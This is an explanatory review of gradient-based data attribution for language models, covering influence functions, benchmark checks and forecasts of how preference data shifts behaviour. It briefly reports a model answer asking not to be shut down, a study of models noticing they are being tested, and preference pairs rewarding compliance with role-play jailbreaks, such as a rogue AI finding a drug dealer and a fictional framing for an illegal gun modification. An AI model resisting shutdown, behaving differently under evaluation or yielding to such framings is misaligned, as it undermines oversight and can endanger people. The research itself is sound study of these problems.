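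Deng and colleagues developed a version of unrolling for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, that tracks these averages as well as the parameters. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tried, its estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects of removing examples from single updates. The correlation was 0.48 for the version that assumed simple gradient descent.

Gu and colleagues use a method that takes less compute and needs one checkpoint and its optimizer state. They rescale the gradients as Adam would at that checkpoint, then compare the rescaled gradients without tracking the rest of the training run.

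These differences determine which methods researchers can use with a public model. The final checkpoint and training data are enough for EK-FAC or LoRIF, and researchers can also use TracIn with Pythia because it has many checkpoints. Unrolling AdamW requires the parameters and optimizer states from every step, so researchers would have to rerun the training between Pythia's checkpoints.

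## What gradient methods have found in pretraining data

Between 2023 and 2026, four research teams used gradient scores to look for the pretraining text that influenced a language model's answers. All four found influential text that did not contain the answer. They searched different amounts of data and checked their scores in different ways, so some of their conclusions are better supported than others.

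### Abstraction and word order

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic, which built the models, called this approach top-down because researchers start with a behaviour, such as reasoning or role-playing, and then look for what produced it. The researchers chose the prompts and answers by hand. For each pair, they scored only part of the pretraining data, sometimes preselecting text that shared words with the pair.

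The influential text became more abstract as the models grew. One query used an answer in which the model asked not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top-ranked passages mostly shared words with that answer, while for the largest they shared its themes, such as survival. In the larger models, English text also had more influence on answers in other languages. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so these answers did not seem to come from a handful of memorised documents.

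However, influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. For example, when a model has to complete "The first president of the United States was", a text that mentions the office before George Washington can have a large influence, but one that names him first has very little, even though it states the same fact. This is probably because the second text trains the model to predict the office from the name, rather than the name from the office.

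Grosse and colleagues checked their EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function on smaller models. The two agreed well, which supports the approximation, but this agreement doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had pretrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the top-ranked passages.

### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) asked whether a model solves a mathematics problem by retrieving an answer it has seen. They also used EK-FAC, on two models from Cohere with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored about five million pretraining documents, or 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered short arithmetic, finding the slope of a line and solving a linear equation.

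Each factual question had a mostly separate set of influential documents. A document that helped with one reasoning question often helped with others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. For example, a page that explains how to calculate a slope, or contains code for it, could help with several slope questions, while a page that just happens to contain the answer to one of them could not.

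The researchers then searched each question's 500 top-ranked documents for the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of factual questions and about 7% of reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30% of factual questions and no reasoning questions. Factual answers therefore depended more on documents that contained them, but for most factual questions, the larger model's top 500 included no such document.

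Ruis and colleagues tested their scoring method separately by removing top-ranked examples from fine-tuning data and retraining. They did not pretrain a model without the procedural documents, so the main finding depends on the scores.

### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

A missing answer could mean that the documents stating it were not in the sample. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* by scoring every example in a corpus. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two passes through the English part of C4, a public collection of web text. The English part contains 365 million examples and 160 billion tokens. Their queries were several thousand prompts about facts, such as where a person was born.

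BM25, the word-matching score that OLMoTrace also uses, was better than the gradient method TrackStar at finding passages that stated a given fact. But TrackStar's top-ranked passages had more influence on the model, measured by taking one more training step on a passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

Many of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, while others made the answer more likely by reinforcing general patterns. For example, text about other people with Finnish surnames could help a model guess that someone called Virtanen was born in Finland. Such passages partly explain the model's answer, but they don't provide a source for the fact.

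The difference between the two kinds of passage was smaller in larger models and after more training. This is hard to reconcile with the results from the Cohere models, where the larger model had fewer documents containing the answer near the top. The two studies used different questions, data and scoring methods, so neither result settles how factual recall changes with model size.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

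Skills such as reasoning about other people are harder to trace than facts, because no particular document contains the answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, therefore compared categories of text. They used four benchmarks:

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA, about people's motives, feelings and likely actions (10,000 questions) | MMLU's social-science questions (3,077) |
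| Science | ARC-Challenge, made up of school science questions (1,172) | MMLU's science and mathematics questions (3,018) |

The method had five steps:

1. They removed repeated documents from the pretraining mix of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. This left about 1.26 billion of 3.87 billion.
2. Classifiers sorted the web pages and PDFs, which make up about 87% of these documents, into 24 topics and 24 formats. Each combination of topic and format is a category, so there are 576.
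3. The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each category, for a total of 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens.
4. They averaged the gradients for each benchmark's correct answers and used TrackStar to score every sampled document against that average.
5. They averaged the scores in each category and standardised the results. A score of +2 means that a category's average was two standard deviations above the mean for all categories.

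SocialIQA's scores across the 576 categories correlated only weakly with those of the other three benchmarks (0.06 to 0.22), which correlated with one another at 0.53 or higher. Social-science knowledge therefore had more in common with science than with social reasoning.

These scores show some of the differences:

| Text | SocialIQA | MMLU social science | ARC-Challenge | MMLU science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
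| Literature in customer-support format | +16.00 | −7.31 | −1.92 | −5.75 |
| Documentation, average of all topics | +0.44 | +2.40 | +1.97 | +2.29 |
| News articles, average of all topics | −0.62 | −1.02 | −0.63 | −0.75 |

Despite its label, the first category is mostly short questions and answers about books, like those a book club might use. It contains only about 34,000 documents, or 0.003% of those the classifiers sorted.

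This one category accounts for 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's pattern (16² out of a total of 576, since the scores are standardised). If we leave it out and recalculate the correlations from the published figures, they rise to about 0.35, so SocialIQA still differs from the other benchmarks, but less sharply.

The finding about literature depends even more on the book-club category. Averaged over all formats, literature scored 1.09 higher for SocialIQA than for the other benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.94. Without the book-club category, the difference would be about 0.22. The result for text about social life, such as family and friendships, is steadier, with a difference of 0.59 and an interval from 0.33 to 0.85.

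Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the text behind social reasoning as narrative and interpersonal. The evidence is stronger for "interpersonal" than for "narrative". Half of SocialIQA's 20 highest-scoring categories were conversational, though the other half were closer to manuals and documentation. Stories, novels and poems fall under creative writing, which did not clearly separate SocialIQA from the other benchmarks. The literature topic instead covers criticism, philosophy and linguistics.

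### Unlearning as a causal check

Matlin and colleagues also tested whether making the model unlearn high-scoring documents would damage the matching skill. Unlearning is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text and is designed to preserve its other abilities. It takes far less compute than repeating pretraining without that text.

Each update combined two gradients, scaled to the same size. One improved the model's predictions on documents from the other 23 topics, and the other worsened its predictions on the documents it was supposed to forget. The researchers stopped when the model predicted those documents no better than the original model predicted shuffled versions of them. They stopped earlier if the model's general knowledge score fell too far.

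For each topic and benchmark, they compared two runs. In one, the model unlearned the 200 documents with the highest influence scores for that benchmark. In the other, it unlearned random documents from the same topic. The measure was:

extra damage = accuracy lost after unlearning top-ranked documents − accuracy lost after unlearning random documents

They repeated this for 24 topics with three random seeds each, giving 72 pairs per benchmark. Matlin and colleagues report these medians:

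| Benchmark | Extra damage (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 |
| MMLU science | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 |
| MMLU social science | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing, and it is modest for a model that started with 80.3% accuracy. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the top-ranked ones. It's unclear how many random documents the model unlearned. The paper's June version describes sets of equal size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, lists 1,000 random documents and 200 top-ranked ones. A larger random set would probably do more damage, so the SocialIQA result would be stronger if the data page is right.

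The 1.6-point figure is the median across all topics, so the effect for literature alone could be larger or smaller. The comparison also supports only the ranking of documents within a topic. It does not test whether literature matters more for SocialIQA than travel does, for example. To test that, researchers would need to compare the damage from different topics.

The check is also not fully independent of the scores. High-scoring documents have gradients similar to the benchmark's, so unlearning them should make the benchmark's correct answers less likely. This was not guaranteed, because the scores are approximate and unlearning takes many steps, and the ARC-Challenge result shows that the prediction can fail. But a successful check mainly shows how sensitive the finished model is to those documents. The single training step in the C4 study has the same limitation.

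Retraining without the documents could give a different result from unlearning them, because similar text might make up for their absence, whereas unlearning can damage everything the documents have in common. Nobody has tested any of these findings by retraining.

Matlin and colleagues repeated the work on two other seven-billion-parameter models: Comma, trained on the Common Pile, and DCLM-Baseline, trained on another open web corpus. Unlearning again had selective effects, but the helpful categories differed with each model and its corpus. Book-club questions may therefore be important only for Olmo 3 and Dolma 3.

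### What the four studies agree on

| Study | Largest model | Text scored | Check on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Part of the pretraining data | Comparison with the response function on smaller models |
| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents | Retraining in separate fine-tuning experiments |
| Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues | 8 billion | All 365 million examples | One more training step on top-ranked text |
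| Matlin and colleagues | 7 billion | 5.68 million documents | Unlearning |

All four studies found that text can help a model without stating the answer, by sharing a theme, method, general pattern or writing style with it. The two studies that separated reasoning from factual knowledge also found that different text supported each, although for Olmo 3 the difference was clear only for social reasoning.

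This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The first two studies used EK-FAC and the other two used TrackStar. Both are gradient methods, so an error common to such methods could affect all four results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

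### Effects of sampling, queries and categories

Searching only a sample of the pretraining data makes rare facts harder to trace than common procedures. If 20 documents in a corpus state a fact, a random sample of one document in a thousand has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. The same sample would include about 100 pages that explain how to find a slope if the corpus had 100,000 of them. A search of a sample can therefore show that procedural text is influential, but if it doesn't find the source of a fact, that is weak evidence that no source exists.

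Matlin and colleagues' sample is biased differently because it gives small categories as much weight as large ones. It includes all 436 pieces of documentation about social life but only 10,000 of the 44 million academic documents on science and technology. It also leaves out the separate collections of code and mathematics, which might matter for the science benchmarks.

This design lets researchers compare a typical document from each category, but it does not show how much each category contributed in total. For example, a category of 34,000 documents with an average influence of 16 would have a total influence of 544,000, while a category of 10.7 million documents with an average of 0.1 would have a total of about 1.07 million. The small category would rank far higher by average, but removing the large one could have more effect. Averages can also hide opposing effects, because a category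 can score zero when half its documents help and half hurt.

The conclusions also depend on the test questions. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that attribution from single test examples can bias the results. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the effect of any one, but the result still depends on the benchmark. On ToMBench, another test of reasoning about people's beliefs and intentions, Olmo 3's three highest-scoring categories were documentation about health, politics and industry, and the book-club category came fourth. Matlin and colleagues' main finding is therefore better supported for SocialIQA than for social reasoning in general.

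Their queries also used the correct answers, even for questions that the model got wrong. The scores therefore show which text supports the correct answer, which is not always the text that influenced the model's answer.

### Which studies outsiders can repeat

Outsiders cannot repeat the Anthropic or Cohere studies, because neither company has published its pretraining data. C4 is public, so another group could train a similar eight-billion-parameter model on it and search the data with TrackStar, but the group would have to pay for the pretraining.

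The Olmo 3 study is the easiest to repeat because its model and data are public. It still used about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Other researchers can avoid most of that cost because HCAI-Lab has released the samples, the influence scores for individual documents and the models after unlearning. They could use these to weight the categories by size or exclude the book-club category from the results, without recomputing the gradients.

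## Whether influence scores identify the real causes

The surest way to check a study like the Olmo 3 one would be to repeat pretraining without the top-ranked documents, but that is too expensive. Researchers instead test attribution methods on smaller models, or on facts whose source they already know. They use four main tests, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four ways to grade a method

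The most direct way to test an example's influence score is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the resulting change with the score. This follows the definition of influence, but one example usually changes a language model so little that differences between random seeds hide the effect. Deng and colleagues avoid most of this noise by leaving the example out of a single update and replaying the rest of the run with the same batches. This measures the example's effect in one update, which differs from the effect of removing it from the dataset if the model trains on it several times.

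Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed testing groups of examples with a measure called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the method's scores for the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction.
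4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs. It is 1 if they are in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed.

The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

For example, the full model that predicts the mean of {2, 4, 9} outputs θ = 5. The influence function estimates that including each point changes θ by −1, −0.33 and +1.33, respectively. A rival method scores each point by its similarity to the full model's output, measured as the negative of its distance from 5, which gives −3, −1 and −4.

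| Training subset | Output after training | Sum of influence scores | Sum of similarity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 4} | 3 | −1.33 | −4 |
| {2, 9} | 5.5 | +0.33 | −7 |
| {4, 9} | 6.5 | +1 | −5 |

The influence scores put the subsets in the right order, so their LDS is 1. The similarity scores have an LDS of −0.5. But the LDS depends only on the order, so it doesn't reflect that the influence scores predict a gap of 2.33 between the lowest and highest outputs when the true gap is 3.5.

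The LDS has other limitations. It adds up scores for individual documents, so a method gets no credit for detecting that one document can substitute for another. If 50 documents state a fact, practically every random half of the data will contain some of them, and the model's answer may hardly vary between subsets. Computing it also takes 100 to 500 training runs, which limits it to small models. In tests on small image and text classifiers, Park and colleagues found that TRAK could match scores fitted directly to thousands of retrained models, at 100 to 1,000 times the speed, and that earlier influence-function methods did much worse.

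A third test is to remove the examples that a method ranks highest and retrain the model. If the model can no longer give the answer, the removed set mattered. The test cannot show which documents in the set were responsible, and it can miss a real influence if similar text remains in the data. Removing the set may also damage other answers, so researchers have to check those.

The fourth test is much easier to run because it needs no retraining beyond the first run. Researchers train a model on documents they know state a fact, then check how highly a method ranks those documents. The test assumes that the model learned the fact from the documents that state it.

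### Word matching against gradients

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) used the fourth test in a benchmark called FTRACE. They found facts that a pretrained model did not know, fine-tuned the model on sentences stating them, and tested whether each method could find those sentences. To save computation, the methods ranked only a short list of candidates that always included the right sentences for each query.

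BM25, which compares words and doesn't use the model, beat both the gradient method TracIn and a method that compares the model's internal vectors. *DATE-LM* (2025) reported a similar result with newer models. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50. The best gradient method placed 23% there, and EK-FAC placed 13%.

Akyürek and colleagues suggested two reasons why their test favoured BM25:

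- The model may have almost known some of the facts already, in which case the fine-tuning sentences taught it little and their gradients give little sign of the fact.
- The queries and the sentences share many words.

They therefore built a second dataset from invented entities, each written in several ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". Gradient methods came much closer to matching BM25's performance on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

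BM25 and TracIn make different mistakes. *FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that BM25 retrieves sentences that share words with a query whether or not they agree with it, and that its precision and recall fell sharply after the researchers paraphrased the queries. TracIn missed sentences that stated the right fact but trained the model to predict a different part of it. For example, a sentence about a capital city can train a model to supply either the city or the country, and the two versions can have unrelated gradients.

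### Stating a fact and teaching it

The studies of pretraining data found that text can help a model answer a question even if the text doesn't state the fact. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model inferring that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. If this is common, a method that ranks other text above the literal statement may be right, but it would score lower on the retrieval test.

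Yu and colleagues tested this by retraining. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on FTRACE's 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. The dataset's annotations list 11,522 examples that state at least one of these facts. The researchers removed that many examples according to each method's ranking and trained again, with eight seeds for the gradient methods and three for the other two rows. Models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 questions on average, and the table shows how far accuracy fell from there:

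| Examples removed | Share of the stating examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts of the same kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state the facts | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's top-ranked | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK's, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| EK-FAC's, as published | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| TRAK's, with the log-odds loss | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC's, with the log-odds loss and top-token scoring | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

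The model still answered most of the questions correctly after every annotated statement of the facts was removed from its training data. It must have relied on something else, such as indirect statements, general patterns or partial knowledge from pretraining. Removing the examples that EK-FAC chose hurt its performance far more, even though they included few of the annotated statements.

Part of that damage was general, since accuracy also fell on other facts of the same kinds. Some of the removed examples probably taught the model how such questions are usually answered. But the drop on the 50 facts was about three times as large, and accuracy on facts of other kinds changed by at most four points. As in the C4 study, BM25 is better at finding a source that states a fact, while a good gradient method is better at finding what the model depended on. Not every gradient method does this well,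 since removing the examples chosen by the published version of TRAK did no more damage than removing the statements of the facts.

### The Controlled Attribution Benchmark

FTRACE has one fixed dataset, so it can't show which property of the data makes a method fail. In October 2026 Yu and colleagues presented the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which lets researchers change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on invented facts, so the model could only have learned those facts from the fine-tuning documents.

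In the first task, each fact is about a made-up function that always returns the same value. Between 1 and 50 documents state each fact, in styles such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a set of software tests. The query is "The output of f2(67) is", and the documents never use that phrasing. An optional set of distractors, one for every real document, copies the query's wording exactly and ends in the right answer, but names a different function.

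The second task teaches sorting rules, such as sending a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

The researchers measured recall. If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the method's N highest-ranked documents. These are the results for 50 invented functions:

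| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 | 50 | Average with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Most other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 even without distractors. On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.00. The task was easy for BM25 because the query and the right documents share the function's unusual name or the rule's property words. Its score shows that the documents contained clear evidence that the gradient methods missed.

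The decline with more documents is harder to interpret. Every run without distractors had about 1,000 updates, so the model trained 200 times on a fact's document when there was only one, but only four times on each document when there were 50. Less repetition may explain some of the fall in recall. Also, the benchmark tests whether a method can find the group of documents that state a fact. When there are 50, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, so a low score for each is consistent with the counterfactual definition.

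TRAK also compresses gradients too far. With 126,976 numbers per gradient instead of the usual 4,000, its recall started at 0.97 and fell only to 0.51. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise finds that projecting gradients to too few numbers can stop TRAK from reliably identifying influential examples. It also finds that treating the model as linear adds a substantial error, though TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. The paper's formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

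### Why averaging over tokens hides the evidence

Most methods score a document by averaging over all its tokens, but only a few tokens express the fact. In the benchmark, a real document has about 240 tokens and a distractor about 12. If ten tokens in the document score 1 and the rest score 0, the document averages 0.04. A distractor with one token scoring 1 and the rest 0 averages 0.08, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest scores in each text gives the document 1 and the distractor 0.1.

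The choice of loss also hides evidence, because the gradient of the ordinary loss, −ln p, on a token is only 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds loss, −ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Let s be the model's raw score for that token, before conversion to a probability. The odds p/(1 − p) are proportional to eˢ, so a small increase in s lowers the log-odds loss by the same amount, whatever p is. It lowers the ordinary loss by only 1 − p times that amount.

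The factor 1 − p is 0.5 for a filler word that the model predicts with a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 for an answer it predicts with a probability of 0.99. If the two tokens have log-odds gradients of the same size, the filler word counts 50 times as much. This is a problem for tracing facts, because the tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so they get little weight. TRAK multiplies each document's score by the document's average 1 − p. In the runs with distractors, this average was below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, and almost 0.2 for the distractors, so the distractors ranked first.

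Yu and colleagues combined the log-odds loss with top-token scoring, which averages the ten highest token scores. In a test with 50 documents per fact, plus distractors, the recall of the simplest method, the dot product of two gradients, rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with top-token scoring alone, to 0.35 with the log-odds loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. Averaged over all the benchmark's settings, the combination raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

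Some failures remained. EK-FAC's average recall on the sorting rules rose from 0.19 to only 0.55, and TrackStar found just 13% of the right documents when there were distractors. The standard version of TRAK cannot use top-token scoring, because it compresses a document's whole gradient at once.

Training did not minimise the log-odds loss, so these scores no longer follow from the derivation of the influence function. The case for them is empirical. The best evidence is the retraining test on FTRACE, where the drop from removing the examples TRAK selected rose from 8 points to 40 with the new loss. Top-token scoring changed the drop by at most six points. It is also difficult to choose how many tokens to keep without already knowing the right documents.

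The gains may be smaller for pretraining data. A model processes most pretraining text only a few times, so it will seldom predict whole documents with 99% confidence. Fine-tuning also lowered the benchmark models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to 31.5% for a model trained on invented functions and to 19.7% for one also trained on distractors. The benchmark's answers were all single tokens, so it provides little evidence about tracing longer ones.

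### Matching form instead of content

A high gradient score can also reflect how a text is laid out. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (September 2026) tested this by changing the subject and the answer format separately. They rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading, mathematics, science and code, in seven formats. The formats fall into three classes: true-or-false judgements, choices from four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format.

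For 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets, the researchers calculated the gradient on the answer. They then compared the datasets in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Some datasets have noisier gradients than others, so they adjusted the result:

adjusted similarity = average similarity between A and B / √(average within A × average within B)

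If the average similarity is 0.08 between two datasets, 0.25 within the first and 0.16 within the second, the adjusted figure is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

Different benchmarks in the same class of format had an adjusted similarity of about 0.4. The same benchmark in two different classes of format had a similarity of about zero, although the questions were identical. The pattern held from early OLMo and Pythia checkpoints to post-trained models, and in Llama and Qwen models.

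Kim and colleagues then examined the published selections of LESS, a method that picks fine-tuning data whose gradients resemble those of a target benchmark. For all three targets they examined, examples in the benchmark's answer format were more common in the selection than in the pool. Examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common for MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a benchmark that uses them. Letter answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, because they were only 0.9% of the pool.

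Choosing text that matches the format can still help, because training on letter answers can make a model better at giving them, which may raise its score. But it is a mistake to conclude that the chosen text taught the subject or the skill. The finding is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns only gradient similarity, computed without curvature, between short fine-tuning answers. Pretraining documents may behave differently.

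The result still gives a reason to recheck the study of Olmo 3's social reasoning. In that study, the influence scores for MMLU's social-science questions resembled those for MMLU's science questions more than those for SocialIQA. Both MMLU sets share a format, which might explain part of the resemblance. Rewriting all the questions in one format and repeating the scoring would test this. Kim and colleagues recommend testing methods on data where format and subject vary independently, and suggest converting a data pool to one format before selecting from it.

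### Errors in methods that follow the training path

Methods that use the record of training have their own errors, which Deng and colleagues divided into three groups in May 2026. Some come from a formula that does not match how training worked, for example because it assumes simple gradient descent when the developers used AdamW. Others come from approximations in the formula, mainly treating the effect of removing an example as linear. The rest, such as rounding differences, come from the hardware and were relatively small.

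They compared estimates with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one update. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for simple gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Same classifier | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
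| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case and more than doubled some correlations, but even the better formula ranked examples poorly at high learning rates. In tests on small image classifiers, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. The ranking within a batch was almost perfect for the last few steps of training and much worse for early ones. This makes it hard to find out what a model learned from text early in pretraining, when the learning rate is often high and hundreds of thousands of updates may follow.

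The researchers offer two remedies besides the AdamW formula. The first is to estimate the error in each example's score, which requires no retraining. In the image classifiers, these estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so a researcher could use them to discard the least reliable scores. The second is to measure influence only a few steps ahead. When the researchers used influence scores to choose training data during a run, this worked as well as or better than measuring influence over the whole run. In one experiment, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

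A short horizon is useful to a developer choosing the next batch, but it doesn't help explain a finished model, because that explanation has to cover the whole training run. The largest language model in these tests had about a billion parameters, so the size of the errors in larger models is unknown.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Influence scores are reasonably good for ranking groups of data. Removing the sets that the better methods chose did much more damage than removing every statement of the facts, so those sets contained text that the model relied on. Averaging over many documents also reduces random errors in individual scores, but not errors that all the documents share, so comparing groups with different formats requires holding the format constant.

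The scores are also useful for choosing which documents to test. A researcher who wants to explain why a model gives a false date could use BM25 to find documents that state it and a gradient method to find others that may have supported it. The researcher could then resume training from a checkpoint twice, once without these documents and once without random documents of the same format and length. Comparing the two runs would show whether the documents matter in that part of training.

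The evidence does not support naming one document as the cause of an answer. The published version of EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time, even with a single source per fact and only 50 documents to search. A pretraining corpus can have more than a billion documents, many of which repeat one another. Yu and colleagues urge caution in using existing methods for copyright disputes or for deciding whom to credit for training data, where a claim may depend on a single document. To support such a claim, a researcher would have to retrain the model with and without the document, using enough seeds to detect a small effect.

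## Tracing behaviour to fine-tuning and preference data

Checking influence scores by retraining is most often practical in post-training. Olmo 3's preference data, part of the Dolci collection, contains about 260,000 pairs of answers, while its pretraining mix has more than a billion distinct documents. A team can remove some of the pairs, repeat the preference training from the checkpoint that preceded it, and compare the resulting model with the original.

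Comparing checkpoints from before and after each training stage also shows which stages to investigate. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often models mention that they may be taking a test. They did so about 1% of the time during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning increased the rate substantially, preference training reduced it to nearly zero, and reinforcement learning increased it again. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed the drop during preference training.

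### How a preference pair changes a model

Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Olmo 3's preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the current model with a copy saved before this stage. P is the probability that the current model gives to a whole answer, P₀ is the probability from the earlier copy, and β is a constant:

margin = β × [ln(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

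loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−margin)))

The margin starts at zero, where the loss is 0.69. Lowering the loss means making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The update follows this direction:

gradient of ln P(chosen) − gradient of ln P(rejected)

The update is largest for pairs the model does not yet separate. At a margin of 2, it has fallen to less than a quarter of its initial strength.

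Because one gradient is subtracted from the other, whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out, and the model learns from their differences, which may include things nobody meant to reward. If the chosen answer is more accurate but also longer and full of bold text, the pair pushes the model towards all three. If the chosen answer complies with a dangerous request and the rejected one refuses, the pair pushes the model towards compliance.

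### Forecasting changes from the preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these changes before running DPO. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that calls the method predictive data debugging and is building it into a commercial product.

Most of their experiments used Dolci but not Olmo. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Dolci's supervised examples and trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal vectors. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped related features into clusters. The forecast then took five steps:

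1. Run both answers in every pair through the fine-tuned model and record which features are active.
2. Group pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer was chosen.
3. Score each feature in each pair as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each cluster of features.
4. Compare the average inside a group of pairs with the average outside it. Chosen answers may activate more features simply because they are longer, and this comparison removes any difference common to the whole dataset.
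5. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and keep only results with the same sign in both.

Suppose refusal features average −0.30 in a group of pairs about crime and −0.05 in all other pairs. The difference is −0.25, so we would predict that training will make the model refuse less often when the subject is crime.

A second version of the method groups pairs by prompt. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

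To test the forecasts, the researchers ran DPO and sampled answers to Dolci prompts from the models before and after it. They compared the changes in features with their predictions. The first version had an R² of 0.9, so its forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes. The second had an R² of 0.58. Many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs), which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

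Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary for a wider audience, gives only the higher figure, which applies to broad tendencies such as formatting and refusals. The summary's strangest examples came from the less accurate version, including a group of preference pairs that rewarded stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Ai2 describes this as a change in Olmo, but the paper tested it in Llama trained on Olmo's data. Both figures come from prompts in the training set, so they don't show how well the method predicts behaviour on new prompts.

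### Compliance with harmful requests

The first version of the forecast predicted that DPO would change refusals, and it found many Dolci pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. One prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, playing a rogue AI, to find a dealer in an illegal substance. The chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

The trained model behaved similarly on new prompts. When a request for help with an illegal gun modification was framed as research for a thriller, the model from before DPO refused, while the model trained on Dolci tried to help.

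Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss of refusals in Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and two Llama models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was trained on Ai2's older Tulu 3 dataset instead of Dolci. DPO improved the models' general abilities but made them refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. This second change was an improvement, and a fix that simply made the models refuse more often would have undone it.

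The researchers tried four ways to prevent the unwanted part:

| Edit | How it works | Effect on refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Removes pairs, or parts of answers, that carry the unwanted signal | Can stop the model learning to comply, but cannot strengthen refusals further |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for a concept from the training signal, or adds it | The most consistent improvement |
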